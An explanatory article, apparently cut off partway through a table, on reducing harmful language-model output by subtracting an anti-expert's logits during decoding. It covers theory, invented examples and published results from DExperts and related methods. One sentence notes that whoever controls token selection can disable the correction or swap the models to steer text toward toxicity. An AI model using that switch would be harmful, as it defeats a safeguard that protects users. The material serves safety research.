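# Can harmful behavior be subtracted from a language model as it generates text?

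## What it means to subtract a harm model

Large language models write text one small piece at a time. At each step, the model scores every piece that could come next, and a program picks one of the high-scoring pieces. To subtract a harm model, the program also runs a second model, built to produce the unwanted kind of text, on the same words. It subtracts a multiple of the second model's scores from the first model's, then picks the next piece using the resulting scores. The first model itself does not change. Researchers used the method around 2021 to keep toxic language out of passages that a model continued from a given opening, and later applied it to chat assistants that receive dangerous requests.

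### From scores to words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens mostly match words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German title that comes to 27 tokens.

For each token in its vocabulary, the network produces a logit, a number that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and dividing each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the differences between logits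 affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged.

If the program always chooses the most probable token, the text comes out generic and repetitive, so most systems sample instead. They draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, add it to the text, and run the model again on the longer text. But a vocabulary holds many odd tokens with tiny probabilities, and together they come up often enough to produce strange sentences, so programs usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing.

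### Why adding scores multiplies probabilities

Adding two models' logits for a token multiplies their probabilities, because e^(a + b) = e^a × e^b. (This leaves a constant factor, which is the same for every token, so softmax removes it.) In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) named this kind of combination, which multiplies the probabilities from several models and then rescales them to sum to 1. One of Hinton's examples is a sentence model in which one expert ensures that the tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. A sentence must satisfy both, because a low probability from either one makes the product low. A low probability from one model has much less effect on an average. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, the average is about 0.25, so the token will still appear often, whereas the product is 0.0005.

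Subtracting logits divides one probability by another. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats this operation as the counterpart of the logical "not" and defines it only relative to something else, as "B without A" rather than "not A". Text also needs such a starting point, because almost every random string of characters is "not toxic". "What this model would write, less what a toxic model would write" at least starts from readable text.

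Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, trained the experts jointly, so that each learned its part in the combination. In a harm-subtraction system, however, the harm model and the model it corrects are usually trained separately. Dai and Du note that separately trained components have no common scale, so someone has to choose their weights when the models are used.

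### The rule

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, stated the general rule for language models:

corrected logits = base logits + alpha × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

The base model produces the output that needs correcting. The expert is a model of wanted text, the anti-expert is a model of unwanted text, and alpha sets the strength of the correction. The rule takes the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability for each token, raises it to the power alpha, multiplies the base model's probability by the result, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The paper's example is the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". A toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word, so the correction lowers the probability of "her" relative to "his". Neither word is offensive in itself, so a list of banned words would not help here.

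A harm model can also work without a separate expert. If the base model fills the expert's place, the rule becomes:

corrected logits = (1 + alpha) × base logits − alpha × anti-expert logits

As an invented example, suppose only three tokens can follow "he grabbed". At a strength of 1, each token's new probability is proportional to its base probability squared, divided by its anti-expert probability.

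| Next token | Base model | Anti-expert | Corrected, alpha = 1 | Corrected, alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| her | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The probability of "her" falls from 40% to 5%. "His" and "the" both become more likely, and they keep their two-to-one odds because the anti-expert gives each of them half the probability that the base model does. "The" rises because the anti-expert gives it a low probability, even though neither model's own probability for it has increased.

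### Where the idea came from

The rule grew out of attempts to control attributes of generated text, such as sentiment, which Liu and colleagues review. CTRL (2019) learned from labeled text, so a user could request a product review with a particular rating. PPLM (2020) used a classifier to adjust a language model's internal activations at each step, which avoided retraining the model but took a lot of computation. GeDi (2020) used language models conditioned on a class of text to estimate how each candidate token would change the odds of that class, and FUDGE (2021) trained classifiers on unfinished sequences for a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues dropped the classification step and combined the models' scores directly. A year later, *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used subtraction to improve the general quality of text, without addressing toxicity. *Stay on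 topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) then borrowed a nearly identical formula from image generators, whose users were already typing negative prompts such as "bad hands" to specify what they did not want in the picture.

### Three sources of the subtracted scores

These lines of work differ mainly in where the anti-expert comes from.

The most literal harm model is one fine-tuned on bad text, meaning that developers continue training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen collection. Liu and colleagues made their anti-expert by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. They made their expert from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. An anti-expert trained on online comments learns their general style as well as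 the abuse, so subtracting it alone would also suppress that style. The expert learns much the same style from clean comments, so taking the difference between the two cancels much of the style and leaves mostly the toxicity. For chat models, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes a system called SafeInfer, whose harm model is fine-tuned on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. That harm model belongs to the same family as the model it is used to correct, which helps because the arithmetic works token by token and needs matching vocabularies.

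With a negative prompt, no second model is needed. Sanchez and colleagues run one model twice for every token, once under the wanted prompt and once under the negative one, and subtract the second set of scores from the first. In their chatbot experiment, the negative prompt was the model's default instruction, and the wanted prompt was the same instruction with a change, such as a request for a sad response. The subtraction exaggerates the change. To use this method against harm, a developer would write a negative prompt that asks for bad behavior. But a chat model trained to refuse may answer such a prompt with a refusal, and the program would then subtract refusals. *CARE* (2025) combines a second model with a negative prompt by running an "uncensored" version of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under an unsafe system prompt.

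The third source is a weaker model. Li and colleagues subtracted the scores of a model with 125 million parameters from those of a related model with 13 billion, on the grounds that small models are more prone to repeat themselves and drift off topic. A weak model contains no definition of harm, so it is not a harm model, but the arithmetic is the same. Li and colleagues note that the small model also favors correct grammar, so penalizing everything it favors would penalize correct English. They therefore added a plausibility mask, which allows only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth that of its top choice. The same problem arises with a model trained on toxic comments, because it has also learned grammar and most of the tokens it favors are harmless.

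Papers use different notation, so their strengths must be converted before they can be compared. Sanchez and colleagues write gamma for 1 + alpha, so their gamma of 3 is an alpha of 2, and a gamma of 1 means no correction. *CARE* subtracts alpha times the unwanted scores but doesn't enlarge the base scores. A strength of 0.5 in *CARE* therefore ranks the tokens exactly as a strength of 1 does in the formula above, but with less sharply peaked probabilities. Several papers also call the base model the "expert" and the subtracted model the "amateur".

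### The appeal of a removable part

Developers normally make a model less harmful by training it. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training: pretraining on enormous amounts of text, instruction tuning, preference alignment, and reinforcement learning for reasoning. In preference alignment, developers train the model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen kind more likely. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine all of its behavior, so developers have no separate component to turn down for a novelist or replace for a children's app. If they change the definition of harm, they have to train the model further.

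Subtraction needs only the base model's output scores. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's interface, which gave them the top 100 tokens at each step. Both alpha and the definition of harm can change from one user to the next. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments and roughly three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity substantially, so a forum with its own definition of abuse could plausibly train its own anti-expert.

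A filter on finished text can also be removed. It classifies a complete answer and blocks it if it is harmful, after which the system must refuse or start again. Subtraction acts before each token is generated, so it can redirect a sentence partway through. However, the filter uses the entire answer, while subtraction adjusts one token at a time and can miss dangerous instructions made up entirely of ordinary words.

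Removability also creates a risk, because anyone who controls the program that picks the tokens can switch the correction off, or swap the expert and the anti-expert to steer toward toxic text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dual-use risk.

### Four tests

The proposal can fail in four ways, and each one gives a test that the evidence has to meet.

- Over-suppression. The subtraction may remove harmless words, topics or answers because they resemble harmful ones. In a chat model this shows up as over-refusal. A good correction leaves a question about killing a computer process alone.
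- Loss of fluency. Every correction moves the text away from what the base model would have written, and the base model is the part that writes well.
- Unseen harms. An anti-expert trained on insults contains scores for insults. Whether subtracting them does anything about fraud, or about an attack phrased in a new way, is a matter for experiment.
- Dependence on strength. If alpha works only within a narrow range, and the range moves with the model or the task, the adjustable part becomes a part that needs constant adjusting. Sanchez and colleagues list this among their method's limitations: a value that suits one context may suit another poorly.

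A method has to pass all of these tests at the same setting, because passing one alone is easy. For example, a model that produces only gibberish would pass a toxicity test.

### What the measures record

Experiments on toxicity mostly rely on an automatic classifier, usually Perspective API, a commercial service that scores a text from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues took 10,000 nontoxic openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection, generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and reported two figures. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over the openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Because both figures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, they are higher than the equivalent figures for a single continuation. A model that wrote something toxic only 3 percent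 of the time, whatever the opening, would have a toxicity probability of about 0.53. The classifiers also make errors, notably with text in minority dialects.

Studies of chat models often use a second language model to judge how harmful responses are. For example, the judge in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) rates each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). The attack success rate is the fraction of prompts that draw a harmful response. The paper measures usefulness and over-refusal separately.

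Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. A reference model computes the probability of a text of n tokens, and the perplexity is the nth root of one over that probability, which adjusts for length. If the reference model gave every token a probability of 1 in 25, the perplexity would be 25. Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing perplexities from models that split text into tokens differently. Liu and colleagues avoid that problem by scoring all their methods with the same larger GPT-2. Perplexity is an imperfect guide to quality, though, because it measures how improbable the text is to the reference model, and dull, repetitive text can score very well.

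Diversity measures are meant to detect that case. Liu and colleagues count the distinct words, word pairs and word triples among the 25 continuations and divide by the length of the text. Li and colleagues calculate what share of the two-word sequences in a single continuation are unique, do the same for three- and four-word sequences, and multiply the three shares. A low value on either measure indicates repetition.

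The refusal rate is the share of requests that a chat model declines. A high rate is good when the requests are harmful, but on harmless requests it is the over-refusal that the first test looks for, so we learn very little from a single rate over a mixed set. The refusal rate also leaves out broken answers. A garbled reply to a dangerous question is neither a refusal nor a harmful response, so a study that counts only harmful responses will record it as a success.

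## Theory: what subtraction does to the probabilities

An ideal correction would remove a model's harmful texts and leave the others in their original proportions. Subtracting an anti-expert's logits instead shifts the model toward any text that is unlikely under the anti-expert. This often includes harmless text, but also misspellings, stray computer code and obscure names.

### Division and exclusion

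Write p(x) for the probability that the base model gives a text x, and p₋(x) for the anti-expert's probability. Subtracting alpha times the anti-expert's logits divides by its probability raised to the power alpha:

new probability ∝ p(x) / p₋(x)^alpha

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) defines negation for image generators by this ratio, with an alpha of 0.5. When the base model also serves as the expert, the numerator becomes p(x)^(1 + alpha). *OGLS-SD* (2026) applies the general rule, with a separate expert, to reasoning. It uses scores conditioned on correct solutions as the expert and scores conditioned on incorrect solutions as the anti-expert.

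Exclusion works differently. Suppose the base model writes a very large number of texts and a perfect judge throws out the harmful ones. If P(harm given x) is the chance that x is harmful, x survives with probability 1 − P(harm given x), so the remaining texts follow

new probability ∝ p(x) × (1 − P(harm given x))

The chance can lie between 0 and 1 because x may be ambiguous, or because x is only the beginning of a text that could turn out harmful or harmless.

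Bayes' rule puts the two formulas in the same terms. If the anti-expert is an accurate model of the base model's harmful texts, then p₋(x) equals p(x) × P(harm given x), divided by the overall share of harmful text. Substituting this into the version without a separate expert gives

new probability ∝ p(x) / P(harm given x)^alpha

Both methods therefore multiply the base model's probability by a factor that depends on the chance of harm, but the factors are very different.

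| Chance that the text is harmful | Exclusion multiplies by | Division multiplies by (alpha = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Certain | 0 | 1 |

Exclusion treats the first two texts as practically equal, because both are almost certainly harmless. Division favors the first over the second by a factor of 10,000. Exclusion gives zero probability to a text that is certain to be harmful. Division leaves that text's weight unchanged and raises the weight of everything else, so it can make the text rare but never impossible.

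### The strength that would make them equal

*Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) works out how strong subtraction must be to exclude unwanted content from generated images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. It is guided by a "score", the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable and how steeply the log-probability rises. Negative prompting subtracts a fixed multiple of the score for an unwanted description.

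The derivation starts from the exclusion formula. Write P for P(harm given x). The logarithm of the formula is

log p(x) + log(1 − P)

The gradient of the first term is the base model's ordinary score. The gradient of the second is −(gradient of P) / (1 − P). Since the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, the second term becomes

−[P / (1 − P)] × gradient of log P

By Bayes' rule, log P equals log p₋(x) − log p(x) plus a constant, and the constant has no gradient. So the gradient of log P is the harm model's score minus the base model's score, and the whole correction is

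corrected score = base score − [P / (1 − P)] × (harm score − base score)

Negative prompting has the same formula with a fixed number in place of P / (1 − P). The correct strength is thus the odds that the image is turning into the unwanted kind. It is about 0.01 when the chance is 1%, exactly 1 when it is 50%, and 99 when it is 99%. In a one-dimensional test where every quantity could be computed exactly, this variable strength reproduced the target distribution and negative prompting failed to. (The method also did well at removing classes of images from image generators.)

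For text, Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026), in *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, derived the equivalent rule:

new probability = p − [P / (1 − P)] × (p₋ − p)

Here p and p₋ are the two models' probabilities for a token, and P is the chance of harm given the text so far. The multiplier is the same as before, but the rule subtracts probabilities instead of logits. The paper is about models that fill in the blanks of a text in any order, but the algebra also holds for a model that writes from left to right.

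Both papers estimate P as the model generates text, because its value isn't known in advance. The program starts with a guess at the overall share of harmful output, and after each token it multiplies the estimate by p₋ / p for that token. In one experiment, the 2026 paper compared a prompt for a sentence about a dairy product with a prompt for a sentence about cheese. The word "cheddar" multiplied the estimated chance of a cheese sentence by about 11, and "yogurt" divided it by about 900.

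These estimates also need tuning. The 2024 method requires a starting guess, an overall multiplier, a number that damps fluctuations, a small offset and a fixed range for the estimate. This is more to set than a single alpha, but the strength then adapts to each text. Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that when a single token determines whether the text is unwanted, the estimate changes only after that token has appeared. The method can therefore react to an unwanted word that it should have prevented.

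### Why a constant strength acts where there is no harm

The 2024 paper illustrates the problem with three points on a plane, the lowest of which is unwanted. Near the unwanted point, the chance of harm is nearly 1 and hardly changes, so its gradient is close to zero and multiplying it by a constant strength gives almost no correction. Near the two wanted points, the chance is tiny but its logarithm changes steeply, so the correction is strong. Multiplying by the odds of harm makes the correction strong near the unwanted point and weak near the wanted ones.

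Koulischer and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from an example with three well-separated points. Real images are far more complicated, and negative prompting has proved useful in practice despite its theoretical flaws.

Language models have a similar problem, though. In an invented example, a model is writing a recipe and has reached "Add a pinch of". The base model gives "salt" 80% and "sugar" 20%. An anti-expert trained on abusive comments, which contain little about cooking, gives each word 50%. With no separate expert and an alpha of 2, subtraction raises "salt" to 98.5%. Both words are harmless, but subtraction nearly eliminates "sugar" because the two models assign different probabilities. If the chance of harm is 1%, exclusion raises "salt" only to 80.3%.

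Subtraction may have little effect once a text is well into a set of dangerous instructions, because the base model and the anti-expert may assign similar probabilities to the next word. If the probabilities are identical, the logits cancel, and the corrected probabilities are the same as the base model's at any subtraction strength. Subtraction is most likely to help earlier, where a harmful text and a harmless one would diverge.

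### When division has no valid answer

Probabilities have to add up to 1. A program can rescale a list of positive numbers to do so only if their total is finite, and for continuous quantities division does not guarantee this. Dai and Du give the condition for two Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with the same center. If the base distribution has variance sigma1² and the subtracted one has variance sigma2², then p / p₋^alpha is a valid distribution only if

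alpha × sigma1² < sigma2²

The reason is that both curves fall toward zero away from the center, and the narrower one falls faster. Dividing by a number that shrinks faster than the numerator gives a ratio that grows without limit, so the result favors points more the farther they are from the center. Suppose the base variance is 4 and the anti-expert's is 1. The condition fails at an alpha of 1 but holds at 0.2, where the result has a variance of 20. Even this mild correction makes the output much more spread out than the base model's.

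The version without a separate expert is somewhat safer. Classifier-free guidance has the same form, and Dai and Du show that it is equivalent to dividing with an exponent of alpha / (1 + alpha), which is always below 1, and then sharpening the result. In the example above, the limit on alpha rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

The most important factor is which model is broader. Classifier-free guidance normally meets the condition because it subtracts a general model, such as a model of "any image", from a more specific one, such as a model of "an image of a dog". Subtracting a harm model reverses this arrangement by subtracting a specialized model from a general one. For example, an anti-expert trained on insults covers much less of the language than the base model, which is the case where division behaves worst.

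A language model's vocabulary is finite, so the total is always finite too. Koulischer and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that changing the logits can't produce an invalid distribution, because softmax rescales whatever it receives. But division still has a related flaw. It favors tokens to which the anti-expert gives almost no probability, rather than points far out in the tails, and many of these tokens are junk.

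### A four-token example

An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows the effect. The "harmful" token might be "kill", which appears mostly in threats but also in harmless sentences. The "neutral" token might be "you", which is somewhat more common in insults than in other text. The junk token is a fragment of computer code. There is no separate expert, so each token's new weight is its base probability raised to the power 1 + alpha, divided by its anti-expert probability raised to the power alpha. All figures are percentages.

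| Token | Base model | Anti-expert | alpha = 1 | alpha = 2 | alpha = 2, junk masked | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60.0 | 25.0 | 82.0 | 25.5 | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| Harmful | 30.0 | 60.0 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Neutral | 9.9 | 14.999 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Junk | 0.1 | 0.001 | 5.7 | 73.7 | 0 | 0.2 |

At a strength of 1, the correction cuts the harmful token from 30% to 8.5%, but it also raises the junk token from 0.1% to more than 5%. At a strength of 2, the junk token becomes the most likely. Its weight is 0.001³ / 0.00001², or 10, while the harmless token's is 0.60³ / 0.25², or about 3.5. Both models give the junk token a low probability, but the base model's is a hundred times the anti-expert's, and a strength of 2 squares that ratio.

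The last column shows exclusion, assuming that 40% of the base model's text is harmful and that the anti-expert describes this text perfectly. Out of 100 texts, 40 are harmful, and 60% of those, or 24, use the harmful token. The base model uses it in 30 texts, so 6 of the 60 harmless texts use it, which is 10%. The same calculation gives 6.5% for the neutral token. The junk token's share can't rise far, because removing 40% of the texts can multiply any token's share by at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67.

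Blocking the junk token solves the worst problem. With an alpha of 2 and only the three ordinary tokens allowed, the output stays fluent. But the harmful and neutral tokens then appear at 2.1% and 1.2%, about a fifth as often as in harmless text. A model corrected this way would avoid "kill" when writing about a computer process, and would even write "you" less often. A junk filter can't fix this over-suppression, because these are good tokens whose probabilities the subtraction has lowered too far.

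An alpha that suits a hostile conversation is too strong for an ordinary one, because the formula for division doesn't include the overall share of harmful text. If 40% of the text is harmful, lowering alpha to 1 and blocking the junk token gives the three remaining tokens 87.0, 9.1 and 3.9%, which is fairly close to exact removal. If only 5% were harmful, exact removal would leave the harmful token at 28.4%, almost where it started, because nearly all of its uses would be innocent. Division would still cut it to 9.1%.

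Exclusion can also go wrong if the program overestimates the harmful share. With an estimate of 60%, the formula would subtract 36 harmful uses of "kill" from a total of 30 and produce a negative probability. The program would have to replace it with zero and rescale the other probabilities. The exact formula is only as accurate as the harm model and the estimate it uses, and a real harm model never perfectly describes what the base model would write at its worst.

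### The plausibility mask

The original contrastive decoding paper (Li et al.) had to deal with junk tokens because it subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's without enlarging the large model's scores. This is plain division with an alpha of 1, and in the four-token example it would give the junk token a probability of about 97%.

In the paper's example, the correct next token was "1961". The large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it about 8 in 100 trillion. Both probabilities were rightly tiny, since the token made no sense there. But the large model's probability was tens of thousands of times the small model's, the highest ratio of any token, so unrestricted subtraction would have selected "NetMessage".

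The opposite error affects tokens that are obviously right. The models split "unicorn" into two tokens, and after "unic" both gave the second half a probability of about 0.99. The difference between their log-probabilities was close to zero, so the correct ending scored lower than some bad continuations.

The plausibility mask handles both cases by removing any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. "NetMessage" falls far below that cutoff. After "unic", the cutoff is 9.9% and the remaining tokens share only 1%, so only the correct ending is left. In the four-token example the cutoff is 6%, which removes the junk and keeps the other three. Liu and colleagues had used a similar safeguard a year earlier. They reduced the base model's vocabulary to its most likely tokens before applying the expert and anti-expert, so that the correction could not bring back an unlikely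 token.

Li and colleagues tested how much the mask mattered by removing it from a system that subtracted the smallest GPT-2 model from the largest. They measured quality partly with MAUVE, a score that is higher when a collection of machine-written text is more like a collection of human text.

| | With the mask | Without the mask |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 17.77 | about 200,000 |
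| Coherence with the opening | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Diversity | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The text generated without the mask was gibberish, but it got a perfect diversity score because random tokens rarely repeat, so diversity isn't enough to judge quality by itself. This result is from 2022, on models that are now very old, and the size of the collapse may differ in newer ones. But the collapse is caused by the arithmetic of subtraction, and newer models also have junk tokens in their vocabularies.

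*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, by Chang, Peng and colleagues, proves that the method can be understood as taking the change in logits from the small model to the large one and extending it in a straight line toward an imaginary, even larger model. The paper points out that this can keep contrastive decoding from giving the most obvious answers. An answer that is easy for both models gains little from the subtraction, and the mask helps only when the large model is confident enough in that answer for the mask to remove the others.

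The mask has another drawback for harm reduction. If the base model gives a single token more than about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the mask removes every alternative and the subtraction cannot change the choice. Li and colleagues wanted this behavior, reasoning that a large model assigns very high probability to a token when the decision is easy, and less to the faults it shares with a small model. This is plausible for repetition and drifting off topic, but less so for harm. Partway through an abusive sentence, a model may give the abusive next word a very high probability, and the mask would then prevent the subtraction from replacing it.

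Adding a separate expert addresses the cause of the junk problem. If the expert and the anti-expert both give a junk token the same tiny probability, their ratio is 1 and the token keeps its low base probability. This may be part of why Liu and colleagues' full method lost less fluency than their version with only an anti-expert.

### Harm that lies in the whole text

So far, x has stood for either a whole text or a single token, but correcting every token is not equivalent to correcting the whole text. A language model computes a text's probability by multiplying its tokens' probabilities, but the program rescales the probabilities after every token, which erases information about how the rest of the text would compare.

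In an invented example, a base model is equally likely to open its reply with "Here" or "There". After "Here" it always gives dangerous instructions, and after "There" it always gives one particular harmless answer. The anti-expert was trained on harmful texts with both openings, so it gives "Here" a probability of 60% and "There" 40%. After "Here", it assigns the same probabilities as the base model, but after "There", it gives the harmless answer a probability of only 1%.

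With no separate expert and an alpha of 1, applying the formula to whole texts leaves the dangerous reply with a probability of 0.7%, while applying it token by token leaves 40%. At the first token the anti-expert has only a slight preference, so the correction is small. The strong evidence comes in later tokens, where it has no effect because the base model has only one way to continue after each opening, and rescaling returns that continuation to 100% whatever probability the anti-expert gives it.

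In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of gap when they multiplied probabilities. They ran GPT-2 on two openings, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities, hoping to get physicists who were also authors. They collected 200 completions and scored each one twice, first multiplying token by token and then multiplying the probabilities of the whole completion. The token-by-token method put too much weight on phrases like "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either opening. The whole-completion method put more weight on names such as Carl Sagan.

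As a check, they scored the completions under a third opening that stated the goal directly, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with these scores at 0.958. The token-by-token scores correlated at only 0.090, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment is a small illustration with an old model. It also multiplies probabilities, whereas a harm correction divides them, but both operations rescale the probabilities at every token.

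Computing the whole-text version exactly is generally impossible, because it requires a sum over every text that the models could write. Chan and colleagues approximate it by writing many texts in parallel. Their program extends each partial text, weights it by how well it fits the whole-text target, and occasionally drops texts with low weights and copies those with high ones. With enough parallel texts, the result approaches the correct distribution, but this requires running the models many times. In harm subtraction, the sum can also be infinite because the number of possible texts has no limit, so the problem with the Gaussians can return at the level of whole texts.

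A closely related problem occurs in image generators. Du and colleagues showed that adding two diffusion models' scores at each step does not produce samples from the product of the two models, even if both models are perfect. They attributed this to the sampling procedure and corrected it by taking additional random steps at each noise level.

Exclusion avoids this problem. In the 2026 paper, Koulischer and colleagues showed that removing a class from the finished data gives the same result as removing it at each step of generation, which is not true of multiplication. This also holds for text written from left to right, provided that P is the chance that the *finished* text will be harmful, given the words so far. In the invented example, this chance is 100% after "Here", so exclusion would never choose that word.

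But this only shifts the difficulty to estimating from the first few words how the text will continue. The running estimate described earlier compares how well two models predict the words already written, so it provides little information when harmful and harmless texts begin the same way.

### Combining several corrections

Developers may want to subtract more than one kind of harm, such as insults and threats, each with its own anti-expert. The program can subtract the logits of any number of anti-experts, but Dai and Du set out two requirements for such a combination to mean what it appears to mean.

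The method starts with a model p(x) and a separate model p(x | c) for each of several conditions c. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x | c) / p(x) is proportional to the probability that x meets condition c, so it acts as an implicit classifier. Multiplying p(x) by all of these ratios gives text that meets every condition. Dividing by a ratio instead makes text that meets its condition less likely.

The conditions must be independent once x is known. This holds, for example, if the text itself settles whether each condition is true. A complete message either contains a threat or doesn't, so knowing that it also contains an insult doesn't change the probability of a threat. When a message is unfinished, though, the conditions can be dependent. Suppose that half of its likely endings are both insulting and threatening and the other half are neither. The chance of avoiding both harms is 50%, but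 a correction that treats them as independent counts the same harmful endings twice and gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Separately trained anti-experts are likely to overlap in this way, because insults and threats share many words. If two anti-experts are identical, the extreme case, subtracting each at strength 1 is the same as subtracting one at strength 2. In the four-token example, that raises the junk token's probability from 5.7% to 73.7%. Strengths chosen for each anti-expert on its own can therefore be wrong for the pair.

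The other requirement is that each model must be accurate on the text that the combination makes likely, which may be text of a kind that the model rarely saw in training. This is hard for a harm model to meet, because the correction is meant to move the output away from the text the harm model was trained on.

Division requires the anti-expert to be especially accurate about unlikely tokens. At an alpha of 2, raising the anti-expert's probability for the junk token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would cut that token's share of the output from 73.7% to 2.7%. A model trained on insults has had almost no reason to learn the difference between those two probabilities. With exact removal, the junk token's share stays at about 0.2% after the same change.

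## Experiments with anti-experts trained on toxic text

Liu and colleagues ran the original experiment in 2021, mainly on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, and repeated part of it on GPT-3 Ada, from 2020. Both models are old by current standards, and they only continue text because they were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The results therefore show what subtraction does to a plain language model, which is a simpler case than a chat assistant.

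The main test used the 10,000 nontoxic openings described earlier, with the correction strength set to 2.0. The researchers applied the correction only to GPT-2's most likely tokens, those that together made up 90% of the probability. They compared using the expert and anti-expert together with using the anti-expert alone, in which case GPT-2 itself took the expert's place. They also tested several other methods, some of which appear below.

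| System | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Three-word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, uncorrected | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Clean expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on clean web text | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| Anti-expert alone | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| Pair, large models | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
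| Pair, small models | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |

Subtracting the anti-expert alone, with no partner model, achieved 84% of the large pair's reduction in toxicity. But the text was much less fluent. Perplexity rose almost four times as much as it did with the pair, and the continuations repeated more phrases.

Used alone, the clean expert was not much less toxic than GPT-2, so most of the pair's effect must come from the difference between the expert and the anti-expert. Further training on clean web text, which changes the base model permanently, reduced fluency about as much as the large pair did and left nearly three times as much toxicity.

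On GPT-3 Ada, the large pair cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111, even though the program had access to only the top 100 tokens. The published figures for Ada cover toxicity but not fluency.

Because automatic classifiers make mistakes, the researchers also hired people to compare continuations from the large pair with those from other systems. Three raters judged each of 960 comparisons. They found the pair's text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. This gap looks small next to the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 in the automatic score, which depends on the worst of 25 continuations. The raters saw randomly chosen continuations, many of which were probably harmless under either system. They did not see text from the anti-expert alone, so nobody checked whether people would find its high-perplexity text bad.

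### Why a matched expert helps

The difference in fluency probably arises because the clean expert cancels the comment style that the anti-expert has also learned. Some invented probabilities illustrate this. The last two columns show how each correction changes a token's probability at an alpha of 2, before rescaling.

| Token | Base model | Anti-expert | Clean expert | Anti-expert alone | Pair |
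|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lol" | 0.1% | 2% | 2% | divided by 400 | unchanged |
| An insult | 0.1% | 2% | 0.05% | divided by 400 | divided by 1,600 |
| "pursuant" | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.001% | multiplied by 10,000 | unchanged |

Subtracting the anti-expert alone penalizes "lol" and the insult equally, because both are 20 times as common in toxic comments as in GPT-2's own writing. It also strongly favors "pursuant", because people seldom write that word in comments. Of the three words, using the expert and anti-expert together affects only the insult.

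*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that style does cancel. The researchers trained a model on positive and negative movie reviews and had it continue the openings of 50 book chapters. Human annotators thought 55% to 65% of the results resembled movie reviews, depending on the version. When the researchers instead used the contrast between the same model's positive and negative predictions to guide GPT-2 XL, the figure fell to between 2% and 16%, compared with 3% for GPT-2 XL without guidance. The guided text still took on the intended tone, so the contrast transferred the sentiment without most of the movie-review style.

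### When "not bad" is too weak a target

Liu and colleagues also used their method to control sentiment, and the anti-expert alone did much worse at that task. They trained one model on nearly 5,000 positive movie reviews and another on nearly 5,000 negative ones. For the hardest test, they selected 2,500 openings that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts, and tried to steer the continuations toward positive ones.

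| System | Positive continuations, neutral openings | Positive continuations, negative openings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
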